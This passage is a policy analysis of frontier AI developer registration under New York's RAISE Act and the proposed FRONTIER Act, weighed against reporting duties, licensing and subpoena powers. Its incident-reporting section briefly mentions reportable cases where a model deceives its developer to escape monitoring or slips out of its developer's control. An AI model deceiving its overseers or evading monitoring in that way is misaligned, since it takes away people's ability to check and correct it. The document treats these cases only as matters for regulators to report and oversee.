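# Mandatory registration of frontier AI developers and what it adds to government investigative powers

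## What registration means, and why its value is disputed

On 10 November 2026 New York State opened an online portal where the largest AI developers must register by 1 January 2027. Infobae reported that they include OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude. From 1 January, the New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), a section of the state's business law, prohibits these companies from developing or running their models that require the most computing power in New York without a current filing. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add a federal register. Filings would go to a new under secretary in the Commerce Department, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Trahan (2026), one of the bill's sponsors.

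Registration is a duty to enter oneself on a public body's list, and to keep the entry current, before or while carrying on an activity. Governments use it for very different purposes. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) points out that a company that incorporates goes on a register and names an agent there to accept legal papers, so that anyone who wants to sue it knows where to start. American laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens register too, but they must also tell the government which pathogens they keep, who has access to them and how they guard them, and inspectors visit to check. Some of the disagreement about AI registers seems to arise because some people have in mind a list of contact details and others a detailed file on each developer.

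### What an official learns, and when

Governments have other ways of getting information, and the differences between them are easiest to see in a single case. A hypothetical developer, Quillon, starts training a large model in February and finishes in June. In July, its own testers find that the model can break into well-defended company networks. Staff use the model internally over the summer, customers get access in October, and in November a customer uses it to attack a hospital.

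If Quillon must register before it trains, an official knows by February that the company is developing frontier AI, who owns it and whom to contact. The official won't learn about the July test from a form that covers only names and addresses. If the form also covers known capabilities, and Quillon has to correct it when the facts change, the official will learn about the test sometime in the summer.

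A reporting duty obliges a company to send the government set information at set times or after set events, whether or not the company is on any list. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, imposed such a duty by requiring developers to notify the federal government of every model above a certain computing threshold. New York has both a register and reporting duties. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers must also send regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models inside the company. Quillon would file an incident report in November, after the attack. It might send a quarterly summary at the end of September, but how much of the July test the summary covered would depend on what Quillon had assessed and how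 fully it wrote that up.

Licensing means that an activity needs prior approval, which the authority may refuse. If Quillon needed a licence to release its model, it would have to submit its test results to the authority before October, assuming the licence conditions covered them, and the authority could refuse the licence.

A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony. In civil investigations, agencies often use a similar tool, the civil investigative demand, which can also require written answers. Either could produce Quillon's July test records in far more detail than any registration form, but someone has to decide to send one. Most likely, an official does so in December, because of the hospital, and doesn't read the July records until that winter.

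In an examination, a regulator uses its standing right to inspect a firm's records and systems and question its staff without suspecting a violation, as bank supervisors do. Examiners who visited Quillon in August could read the test log and question the people who ran the test, but they could also spend the whole visit on the accounts and never look at the log.

Registration and licensing overlap more than these definitions suggest. Where the law bans an activity without registration, a company must register to operate, much as it would need a licence. The difference is that the registering office does not judge whether the activity is safe, and a complete and truthful filing is enough. But if the office can also remove a company from the register, registration works more like a revocable licence. Under American securities law, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke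 a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its stock.

Reporting requirements can also grow into licensing. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) lays out a path on which companies first notify the government of planned training runs, later have to submit a risk assessment, and may eventually need approval before they start. People who oppose licensing therefore have some reason to scrutinize a modest register, even if its designers intend it to stay modest.

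### Why the laws count computing operations

The AI laws use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to determine which developers must register. New York's law and the FRONTIER Act both set the threshold at 10^26 operations and call a general-purpose model above it a frontier model. Ten thousand chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would take about 290 days to reach that threshold.

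A common rule of thumb is that the main training run takes six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. Training a model that uses one trillion parameters to process each token on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or about 1.02 × 10^26, operations, which is just over the threshold.

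Regulators are concerned with what models can do, and they use compute as a proxy because more of it has tended to produce more capable models. A company can also estimate its compute when it draws up the budget, before there is a model to test. McKernon and colleagues thought that capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, would be the better criterion in principle. But in 2024 they judged the available tests inadequate and fell back on compute, parameter count and amount of training data, which are closely linked.

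A compute threshold tends to miss models that are dangerous despite being trained with less computing. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) proposed such a threshold only as a first way to identify the models that matter, since better data and algorithms can achieve the same performance with less computing. A specialised model, such as one for biology, might be dangerous well below 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore a reasonable way to choose which companies to question, though it doesn't reliably predict their answers.

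### The case for a register in 2023

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, governments knew roughly as much about such systems as the companies had chosen to tell them. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) took this as their starting point in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*. Gillian Hadfield held a chair in technology and society at the University of Toronto and advised OpenAI; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the think tank that published the piece; Tim O'Reilly headed a technology publisher. They wrote that even the developers could only guess at what their competitors had, and they objected on democratic grounds to leaving knowledge of these systems entirely with executives who answer to shareholders.

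Under their scheme, anyone developing a model near or slightly above GPT-4's level would have to register it with a secure government office, which in the United States might sit in the Commerce, Energy or Homeland Security department. The developer would confidentially describe the model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities, but would not hand over the model or the data files. A developer that filed deceptively would at least lose its registration. Deploying or using an unregistered model would be unlawful, so the rule would bind customers as well as developers. A bank buying access to a model could ask for proof of registration, and a developer without it would lose the sale.

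The register proposed by Hadfield and colleagues included no safety standards. They argued that existing law already prohibited many of the worst uses, and that to enforce it, officials mainly needed to know who was responsible for which model. Running the register would also build a staff who understood the technology. They accepted that licensing might follow for some uses, such as managing the power grid, and called registration a foundation for it.

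They expected one immediate benefit. Scrupulous companies would register, and those that evaded so light a duty would attract closer scrutiny. This part of the argument is weaker than it first appears, because a register lists only the companies that came forward. To find the others, an official needs another source, perhaps a customer, a former employee or a chip supplier. The ban on using unregistered models helps by giving customers a reason to check, but it does little about a developer that keeps its model in-house.

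McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed the idea in detail a year later. Their register would also cover compute, hardware, security measures and the results of the developer's own evaluations. Developers would confirm or update their entries twice a year, and those that failed to comply would pay a fine set as a percentage of annual turnover. However, developers would have to file before public deployment, not before training, so Quillon could have kept its July result private until October without breaking any rule.

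Anderljung and colleagues made the more general argument, also in July 2023. Their white paper had 24 authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies, again including Hadfield. They argued that governments lacked "regulatory visibility", meaning an understanding of the technology and of the people and resources behind it. A regulator without it may pursue the wrong targets, choose remedies that don't work, or cause harm it didn't foresee.

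They thought the problem worse for frontier models than for most products, because dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly and a model can spread beyond its developer's control. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within a week users had posted its weights (the parameters that let anyone run it) on several websites. An official who learns what a model can do only after its weights have spread has few options left. Companies also use models internally before releasing them, so the effects may begin before the public has heard of the product.

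All of this is a good argument for governments to get information early, but a less direct one for a register. Anderljung and colleagues listed registration alongside mandatory reporting as one of several ways to give regulators visibility, which also included voluntary disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection. They added that regulators might need powers to demand information and inspect sites, which are similar to the powers that sceptics of registration now propose instead.

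### The sceptical reply

Since 2023, California, New York and Illinois have all passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as John Bailey sets out in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), published by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Officials no longer depend wholly on what companies volunteer, so a register would add less to what they know than it would have in 2023.

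No one needs a register to identify the leading developers, either. McKernon and colleagues themselves wrote in 2024 that only a handful of labs could build frontier models. Congressman Scott Franklin, praising the FRONTIER Act in a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, likewise described its targets as a "handful of companies". New York requires developers to register only if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, and companies that large are easy to identify.

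On this view, a list of developers uses public money and company time to record information that is already public. An official who wants to know what a model can do can subpoena the test results, and an examiner can interview the people who ran the tests. A registration form contains only what the company's lawyers were willing to write. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) partly supports this view. It treats disclosure as a foundation that often needs to be supplemented by independent verification, and warns that developers alone do not fully understand the risks of what they build.

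Published criticism of AI registers has tended to focus more on feasibility than on duplication. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that each might fail to fix the problem it was meant for. Cuéllar, who had argued for a register the year before, co-wrote it. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, a policy brief on the same work from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, warns that a licensing regime needs a dedicated agency and clear eligibility criteria, which could take years to set up, and that its costs could fall hardest on poorly funded developers. The brief adds that many of these concerns also apply to registration. They apply less to New York's version, which already has an office to run it and leaves out small companies, but neither feature answers the duplication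 objection.

Defenders of registration can answer that the handful may grow, and that an official needs some reason to send a subpoena. How strong those answers are depends on the evidence about what a regulator learns through registration that it would otherwise learn later or not at all. For Quillon, the fact that matters is the result of the July test. A register is worth having if it gets that result, or at least a reason to ask for it, to an official before a subpoena or an examiner would have.

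## Who must register and what they must file: New York and the FRONTIER Act

A developer has to register under New York's law or the FRONTIER Act only if it meets two tests, one on computing and one on money. The computing test in both is whether the developer used more than 10^26 operations to train a general-purpose model. Under the amended New York law, as published by the New York State Senate, that total includes the main training run, fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of data), reinforcement learning (training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did) and any other material modification. The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has nearly the same wording.

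For a model near the threshold, these later stages can decide whether the law applies. Suppose Quillon, the hypothetical developer, trains a model that uses a trillion parameters for each token on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, the main run takes 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is under the threshold. In reinforcement learning, the model then generates 1.5 trillion tokens of attempts and is trained on all of them. That training takes another 9 × 10^24 operations and brings the total to 9.9 × 10^25, still just under the threshold. Generating the attempts, at roughly two operations per parameter per token, adds 3 × 10^24 more, which brings the total to 1.02 × 10^26 and makes Quillon's model a frontier model.

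Both texts count computing "for" reinforcement learning, which seems broad enough to include generating the model's attempts, but neither is explicit. A company that wanted to avoid registering could argue that this computing doesn't count.

The two texts also differ on when a newcomer first qualifies. In New York, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a training run that it intends to take past the threshold, so Quillon would qualify in February. The federal definition covers a company that has "initiated the training of" a frontier model, but it defines a frontier model by the computing that went into it, not the developer's intent. Quillon's lawyers could argue that no such model exists until the run passes the threshold, which in this example happens near the end of training.

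### The money tests, and who escapes them

New York requires large frontier developers to register, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer and its affiliates must, over the preceding 36 months, have taken in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on developing AI, including training, security and evaluation. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that share an owner with it.

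Here is how the tests sort five imaginary companies, each with a model above 10^26 operations and some activity in New York:

| Developer | New York | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| $600 million in sales last year, $3 billion spent on AI over three years | Registers | Registers |
| $200 million in sales last year, $3 billion spent on AI over three years | Exempt | Registers |
| $600 million in sales last year, $800 million spent on AI over three years | Registers | Exempt |
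| No sales, $3 billion spent on AI over three years, independent | Exempt | Exempt |
| No sales, $3 billion spent on AI over three years, owned by a company with $50 billion in annual sales | Registers | Registers |

Neither scheme requires an independent laboratory with no sales to file. A minority investor's revenue, however large, doesn't change this, because a minority investor does not normally control the company. Investors can fund such a laboratory for years while it trains very capable models and uses them only in-house. It would have no customers to ask questions and no product for outsiders to test, so officials would need a register more to learn about it than to learn about a famous company.

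New York's test has a second gap because it uses sales from the preceding calendar year. A developer whose sales pass $500 million in March 2027 becomes a large developer only on 1 January 2028. The FRONTIER Act repeats its test on the first day of every month, but a company that newly qualifies then has 90 days to file.

The federal bill's drafters seem to have noticed part of the problem. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that a discussion draft released in June 2026 covered developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. By July the drafters had lowered the revenue figure and added the spending test. Spending is the better test because it shows that a company is building something large, whether or not anyone has bought it yet. It's less clear why the bill keeps a revenue test. It may be meant to spare start-ups,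 but a start-up that has spent a billion dollars on AI can handle the paperwork.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers, identified for instance by their total spending on AI research, rather than to individual models that meet a technical definition. Training compute has become a less reliable guide to a model's ability, since a developer can get better answers from the same model by letting it compute for longer before it replies. Many of the risks also depend on what the company does across all its models, such as how it guards model weights and what it lets unreleased models do.

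Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) that developers will have trained between 45 and 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028. A register of models would need constant additions, but one company may train many of the models, so a register of companies could stay short. New York and the FRONTIER Act both combine the two approaches. A company comes into scope because of a model, its finances determine whether it must register, and it files information about itself.

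Neither threshold can easily be adjusted as technology improves. The FRONTIER Act lets the new under secretary in the Commerce Department change the compute, revenue and spending figures by regulation, but only upwards. The under secretary must take account of advances in algorithms, but those advances are a reason to lower the compute figure. If a dangerous model needed only 3 × 10^25 operations to train in 2029, Congress would have to change the law to lower the threshold. New York's figures are set in the statute, and the office that administers it can use the yearly reports it must write from 2028 to recommend changes.

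New York's amended definition of a frontier model drops a rule that would have helped. The version of the law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also counted a model as a frontier model if a developer had spent at least $5 million distilling it from another frontier model, as Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes. Distillation means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, which can give the smaller model much of the larger one's ability with far less computing.

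### What New York's form must contain

Section 1428 of New York's General Business Law opens with the ban on developing or running frontier models without a current filing, which the law calls a disclosure statement. The developer must also have paid its share of the costs. The New York State Senate's text then sets out what the statement must identify:

- the developer and every name under which it does business
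- the address of its main place of business and of each office in New York
- its significant owners
- a first, second and third contact, with contact details

The first contact must take inquiries about the law from the office or other government bodies. This is a small practical gain, because an official at another agency with an urgent question about a model would know whom to call and would have two other contacts to try if nobody answered.

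The longest requirement concerns ownership. A privately held developer must list everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the preceding five years. Beneficial owners are the people or organisations that actually own the stake, even if a shell company holds it on paper. A publicly traded developer must list only owners of 50% or more. Most listed companies have no such owner, so Quillon would probably have nobody to list if it went public. Officials could still find its largest shareholders, because federal securities law already requires investors to disclose stakes above 5% in listed companies. The New York rule therefore adds the most information when a developer is private and its investors have no other reason to identify themselves.

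A developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if ownership of the frontier model is transferred or anything in the last filing changes materially. The state charges large developers proportionate shares of the cost of running the entire law, including handling incident reports and keeping the list. The office must publish the names of the developers that have filed but leave out their contact details.

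The statement doesn't have to include anything about a developer's models, such as their names, how many there are, or the computing used for each. If Quillon registered for an earlier model, it has nothing new to file when it starts another training run in February. For an official to learn that month that Quillon builds frontier AI, the run would have to be its first, or the company would need to have just become large enough to be covered.

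### The federal version

Section 4(k) of the U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act requires almost the same information as New York. A developer must list its names, its main address, all its American offices and three contacts, and the same 5% and 50% ownership rules apply. The under secretary must publish the list of filers without their contact details, as in New York.

The FRONTIER Act differs from New York's law in how registrations would be kept current. A developer would have to renew every year and report a transfer of a model or a material change by the day it happened. The fees would cover only the cost of registration. The duty to register would begin one year after the bill became law or 90 days after a developer first qualified, whichever was later. If Quillon qualified in February, it could therefore train until at least May before it had to register with the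 federal government.

### The cost of not registering

A developer that fails to file in New York faces a civil penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, plus whatever share of the costs it owes. A full year of penalties comes to $365,000, which is about 0.07% of annual revenue for a company at the bottom of the size test, with $500 million a year.

The FRONTIER Act's penalty of $10,000 a day comes to $3.65 million a year. For a company with only $50 million in revenue over three years, that is more than a fifth of average annual revenue. But the bill covers such a company only if it also spent at least $1 billion on AI over the same three years, so the penalty is at most about 1% of its average annual AI spending. A penalty of that size would not deter a developer that badly wanted to stay hidden.

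Heavier penalties may be available. New York's attorney general can sue a large developer that fails to transmit a required document for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A disclosure statement looks like such a document, and under section 1428 the daily penalty is in addition to any other. The federal bill has a general penalty of up to $1 million a day for violating section 4, which contains the registration rule, and the U.S. Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction. If those provisions apply to registration, a developer that failed to register for a year could owe up to $365 million. A court might decide instead that the specific $10,000 penalty replaces the general one, since Congress would have little reason to set a smaller penalty if the larger one already applied.

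New York's penalty clause applies to anyone who develops or runs a "large frontier model" without a filing. The law doesn't define that term, though it defines frontier models and large frontier developers. A court would probably read the clause sensibly, but a company facing a serious penalty would raise the missing definition. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reported that a state spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that fail to register.

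### Neither form covers capabilities

Neither New York nor the FRONTIER Act lists a model's capabilities among the required contents of a filing. A developer could complete either form truthfully without disclosing a test result, a safety measure or the existence of an unreleased model. Developers must report material changes, but only to information already in the filing. When Quillon's testers find in July that the model can break into company networks, the company has no change to report, because its names, offices, owners and contacts are the same.

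New York officials receive information about capabilities through duties other than registration. These duties all apply to large developers, and would apply equally if the state kept no register.

A large developer must publish a safety framework explaining how it identifies and manages catastrophic risks. The framework must set out the thresholds at which the developer would consider a model's capabilities dangerous, how it tests for them, how it protects unreleased weights and how it handles the risks of internal use. The developer must review the framework yearly and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days. An official who read Quillon's framework could learn that the company tests for hacking ability, but would not find the July result there.

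Test results appear in the transparency report, which a developer must publish before or when it deploys a new frontier model. In it, large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how much outsiders took part. Quillon would publish this report in October, when customers get access, after its staff had used the model all summer.

The quarterly summary of internal-use risk assessments is the only regular filing aimed at that earlier period. Guidance from the Department of Financial Services, which contains the office in charge, makes it due 30 days after the quarter ends, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Quillon's summary for July to September would be due on 30 October, so an official might read about the July test only after the model had gone on sale.

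The official might also find nothing about the July result in the summary. The summary covers "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. A model that breaks into networks when a person directs it fits that definition poorly. Quillon could reasonably treat the July result as a fact about what customers might do with the model and leave it out of a report on internal use. The FRONTIER Act's definition also covers help with developing a cyber weapon.

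Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but only those that involve harm or something close to it. In New York, they must report the theft of a model's weights or the loss of control of a model only if it results in death or bodily injury. They must also report harm from a catastrophic risk, and any case where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises such a risk. A worrying test result is not an incident. Even the November attack on the hospital would count only if it met the definition of catastrophic risk, which requires harm to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, or if the model had escaped its developer's control and injured someone. If a customer directed the attack and the hospital recovered within a day, Quillon might not have to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, developers would have to report stolen weights and loss of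 control even if no one was injured, but a customer's misuse would still have to meet that bill's own definition of catastrophic harm.

### Whether New York could add capabilities to the form

The required contents may be only a minimum, because section 1428 also provides that the statement "shall contain all the information required by the office". The office is DIGIT, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, inside the Department of Financial Services. If that wording means what it appears to mean, DIGIT could add a question about dangerous capabilities to the form.

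The statute's wording and the legislature's findings both give some support for reading them that way. The sentence comes before the list of names, addresses, owners and contacts, and it would add nothing if it referred only to those items. Courts generally try to interpret a statute so that every phrase has an effect. In the findings at the start of the March 2026 amendment, the legislature calls for mandatory and standardised disclosures to the government and mentions monitoring in case dangerous capabilities emerge.

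A company could reply that the same sentence concerns the "form and the manner" of filing, so the extra information means practical details, such as a tax number or proof that the filer works for the company. Courts often read a general phrase in light of the specific ones around it. The listed items here, such as an office address, all concern corporate identity, and a detailed account of test results is a very different kind of information.

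Section 1429 gives DIGIT a second basis. It authorises rules to implement the law and adds that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would further safety and transparency. Its non-exhaustive examples include information following an incident and the delivery of safety frameworks to the office. The natural reading is that DIGIT may also adopt such requirements, because it needs no permission merely to consider them. But a company challenging a requirement would first argue that "may consider" does not authorise DIGIT to impose one.

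DIGIT probably can require information about capabilities. Doing so through a formal rule, after public notice and comment, would be safer than adding a box to the form. But the form has an advantage over a separate report, because a developer must renew its statement whenever the reported information materially changes. If the statement covered known dangerous capabilities, Quillon would have to file again in the summer. The law does not set a number of days for refiling, so DIGIT would need to set one.

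For now, DIGIT does not appear to ask developers what their models can do. According to National Law Review's account of the department's guidance, a large developer sets up access to the portal, confirms that its representative may act for it, and submits the required disclosure information. The account also covers renewals and fees, but mentions no question about model capabilities.

The office is also very new, and got its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Asking about capabilities is useful only if someone can judge the answers, and in its first year DIGIT will also have to read safety frameworks, quarterly summaries and incident reports. New York may be starting with names and addresses because that is what such a small office can handle.

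The FRONTIER Act would give the under secretary less discretion over what developers must file than New York gives its office. The registration section lets the under secretary prescribe the form and manner of filing, but it lacks New York's phrase about all the information the office requires. The omission looks deliberate, because under the same bill incident reports must include any additional information that the under secretary requires by regulation. A separate provision on submissions mentions approaches, formats and procedures, terms that hardly extend to new subjects such as test results. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes the rulemaking power as narrow.

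### What New York gave up when it added the register

The December 2025 version of New York's law did not require developers to register. Hochul signed it on 19 December after legislators agreed to amend it in the new year, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. She had complained in a memorandum that the bill would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's and added the registration duty.

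The December version would have let officials see more in one respect. According to Mondaq, it required developers to keep their safety protocols for five years and make unredacted copies available to the attorney general and the state's homeland security and emergency services division. These protocols, the forerunners of today's safety frameworks, had to cover the company's internal testing and risk-assessment procedures.

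That right of access is missing from the March text. A developer may black out parts of its published framework to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify what it removed and keep the full version for five years, but the law gives DIGIT no express right to see that version. Section 1429 says DIGIT may in future consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, which suggests that they do not yet have to submit even the public version.

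How much this would have mattered for Quillon is uncertain. A protocol describes how a company tests, and a result from July might never appear in it. But an official with the full document in the spring could have seen that Quillon planned to test for network intrusion in the summer, and could have asked about the results. Nothing on the register would prompt that question. The amendment did create DIGIT and give it confidential summaries on internal use. Both are worth having, but they came from the reporting rules and the new office rather than the register. The register added ownership information, reliable contacts, a public list and a way to pay for the work.

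### California without a register

Comparing New York's law with California's SB 53 helps show what registration adds, because SB 53 has much the same reporting duties but no register. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and uses the same two thresholds, 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers must publish safety frameworks and send summaries of their assessments of internal-use risk to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, compared with 72 hours in New York. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, which the text of New York's law does not.

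California officials receive much the same kinds of information about capabilities as New York officials, though incident reports may come later. But California has no official list of the companies that owe these reports, so its officials may have to work out who they are. This is a minor inconvenience as long as the large developers are all well known. It would be a bigger problem if a little-known company crossed both thresholds and filed nothing, because officials who don't expect a report won't notice that it is missing. With a register, officials can check each quarter which of the listed companies have filed.

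New York requires only large frontier developers to register, but every frontier developer must report incidents and produce at least a basic transparency report. A developer with $300 million in revenue and a model above the threshold must report a serious incident within 72 hours, even though DIGIT may never have heard of the developer. Extending the register to all frontier developers would close this gap with little added burden, perhaps with a shorter form for smaller ones. It would also cover laboratories with no sales.

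### Finding a developer that has not registered

Most unregistered developers would be easy to spot if they sold a product. DIGIT, customers and competitors could compare the list of registered developers with the transparency reports that companies publish when they release models. But those reports don't have to state how much computing a developer used, and a private company might not publish its revenue. To determine whether a company must register, DIGIT would have to ask for this information and might have to compel an answer.

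A developer that uses its model only in-house publishes no transparency report, so officials would depend on people who know about the model, most obviously employees. California's whistleblower protections might bring more of them forward. The public can also report suspected incidents to DIGIT. New York's new testing centre at Binghamton University is unlikely to help because, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*, it can study only what companies disclose publicly.

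Computing use is easier to trace. A run of 10^26 operations takes roughly 10,000 chips running for 290 days, or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour per chip, renting them would cost some $140 million. A cloud company would notice a customer of that size and could tell an official who it was and when it started. This would work even for a laboratory with no sales or public profile, and as early as February, while the run was under way.

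In January 2024 the Commerce Department, acting under President Biden's executive order on AI, proposed a similar rule that would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who train large models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal did not cover American customers, so Quillon would not have been reported. Neither New York's law nor the FRONTIER Act requires anything of cloud companies, although a short rule would be enough. Cloud companies would report any customer whose use passes a set number of chip-hours, and the registrar would check the name against the list.

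Such reports would still miss a developer that uses its own data centre, and a developer that wanted to hide could split its work among several cloud providers. Cloud companies can also see how many chips a customer uses more easily than what it uses them for, so a customer that answers questions for millions of users may look much like one that trains a model. Records of chip sales could fill some of these gaps, since a company that builds its own data centre has to buy the hardware from someone.

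### Where the federal bill stands

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is still in committee. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space and Technology Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that in September the bill's lead sponsor, California Republican Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November.

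The November elections then gave Democrats control of the next House. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Politico reported at the time that Lori Trahan, the bill's leading Democratic sponsor, was reworking it and might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. Her version would widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build new models with little human involvement. Those disclosures would provide more information about capabilities than anything in the present registration section, though it is not yet known whether they would go on the register or into a separate report.

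Whether New York's register survives depends partly on which version of the bill becomes law. The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting about catastrophic risk, and Trahan's summary lists New York's law among its targets. It doesn't mention state registers, so a court might have to decide whether registration counts as transparency. The reworked bill would override only state laws less strict than the federal one. New York's register could be overridden even then, because it requires renewal only every two years and has a smaller daily penalty than the federal bill.

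The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, two days after New York's law takes effect, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then. Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair the Energy and Commerce Committee from January, according to *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (Keith, 2026). The registration duty in the FRONTIER Act's current text begins a year after enactment, so New York's list will have been running for about a year, and probably longer, before any developer has to file with the federal government.

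## What subpoenas and other compulsory demands already reach

Neither register records what a model can do, so an official who wanted Quillon's July test result would have to get it another way, most directly by demanding it. Several American agencies can compel a company to hand over records and answer questions, and courts seldom stop them. A demand to Quillon would probably succeed if an official thought to send one.

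### One demand from start to finish

Suppose that in December a lawyer at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition and deceptive business practices, notices that Quillon advertised its model as useless to hackers. If the company's own testers had found the opposite in July, the advertising may have been deceptive, and the FTC has legal authority to investigate. The lawyer also needs a resolution from the commissioners authorizing compulsory demands on the subject. The commissioners passed a general resolution for AI products in November 2023, meant to last ten years.

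The staff draft a civil investigative demand, and a commissioner signs it. The demand must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may have broken. A request for every document about safety could cover millions of pages and would give Quillon good grounds to object. A better draft would ask for the records of any test run between June and October of the model's ability to break into networks, and for a sworn written answer on who saw the results and when.

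The FTC serves the demand on 11 January and gives Quillon 30 days to answer. The agency's rules require lawyers for the two sides to talk within 14 days, and what Quillon hands over depends largely on that conversation. Quillon might offer a summary of the test while the staff insist on the full log. The two sides might then agree on which employees' messages Quillon will search, and the staff might let it deliver the results in batches.

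If Quillon wants to contest the demand, it has until 31 January, 20 days after service, to petition the commissioners to narrow or cancel it. The commissioners then have 40 days to decide, which is 12 March if Quillon files on the last day. The petition normally goes on the public record, so a company that hasn't told its investors about the investigation has a reason not to file one.

If Quillon loses and still refuses, the FTC has to ask a federal district court to order compliance, and Quillon risks penalties for contempt only if it disobeys that order. A ruling may take months, and an appeal can add a year or more. FTC lawyers might read the July log in February if Quillon cooperates, or a couple of years later if it doesn't. Even then, Quillon could withhold anything covered by attorney-client privilege, such as a memo in which it asked its lawyers what the result meant for its liability.

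### Why an agency needs no evidence of a violation

A judge deciding whether to enforce an agency's demand would apply the test in the US Supreme Court's *United States v. Morton Salt Co* (1950). The inquiry must be within the agency's authority, the demand must not be too indefinite, and the information must be reasonably relevant to the inquiry. The agency doesn't have to show that the company has probably broken the law.

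In that case, the FTC had ordered Morton Salt, International Salt, 18 other producers and a trade association to stop certain pricing practices. A court upheld the order, and the companies reported that they had complied. About four years later, on 2 September 1947, the FTC demanded new reports within 30 days, including a complete statement of each producer's prices and terms of sale since January 1944. It had no evidence that anyone had resumed the old practices. The trade association and some of the producers answered, but Morton and International said the FTC had no power to require the reports. The government sued them, lost in two lower courts, and won in the Supreme Court in February 1950, 29 months after the demand.

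Justice Robert Jackson's opinion rests on the difference between a court and an agency. A court decides disputes that other people bring to it, so it should not look for its own evidence. Congress gave the FTC a continuing duty to prevent unfair practices, which it could hardly do by waiting for proof to turn up by chance. Jackson compared the agency to a grand jury, which can investigate on suspicion that someone is breaking the law or "even just because it wants assurance that it is not". He also wrote that corporations have a weaker claim to privacy than individuals, partly because they owe their legal existence to the public.

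The FTC could therefore have questioned Quillon in October, the week its model went on sale, simply to check that its advertising was true.

Courts were once stricter about such demands. In *FTC v. American Tobacco* (1924), the Supreme Court refused to let the agency go through tobacco companies' correspondence with their customers. The Court described the investigation as resting only on hearsay or suspicion, but it would have refused even if the FTC had had substantial evidence. *Morton Salt* left that limit on sweeping demands in place. It also made it harder for companies to object to the burden of a demand if they had never asked the agency to reduce it, as Morton and International had not.

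Judges still block some demands. In August 2025 a federal judge stopped the FTC from enforcing one against Media Matters, a liberal media watchdog, after finding that it was probably retaliation for the group's reporting. An AI company in a public dispute with the administration might make the same argument.

### Four powers compared

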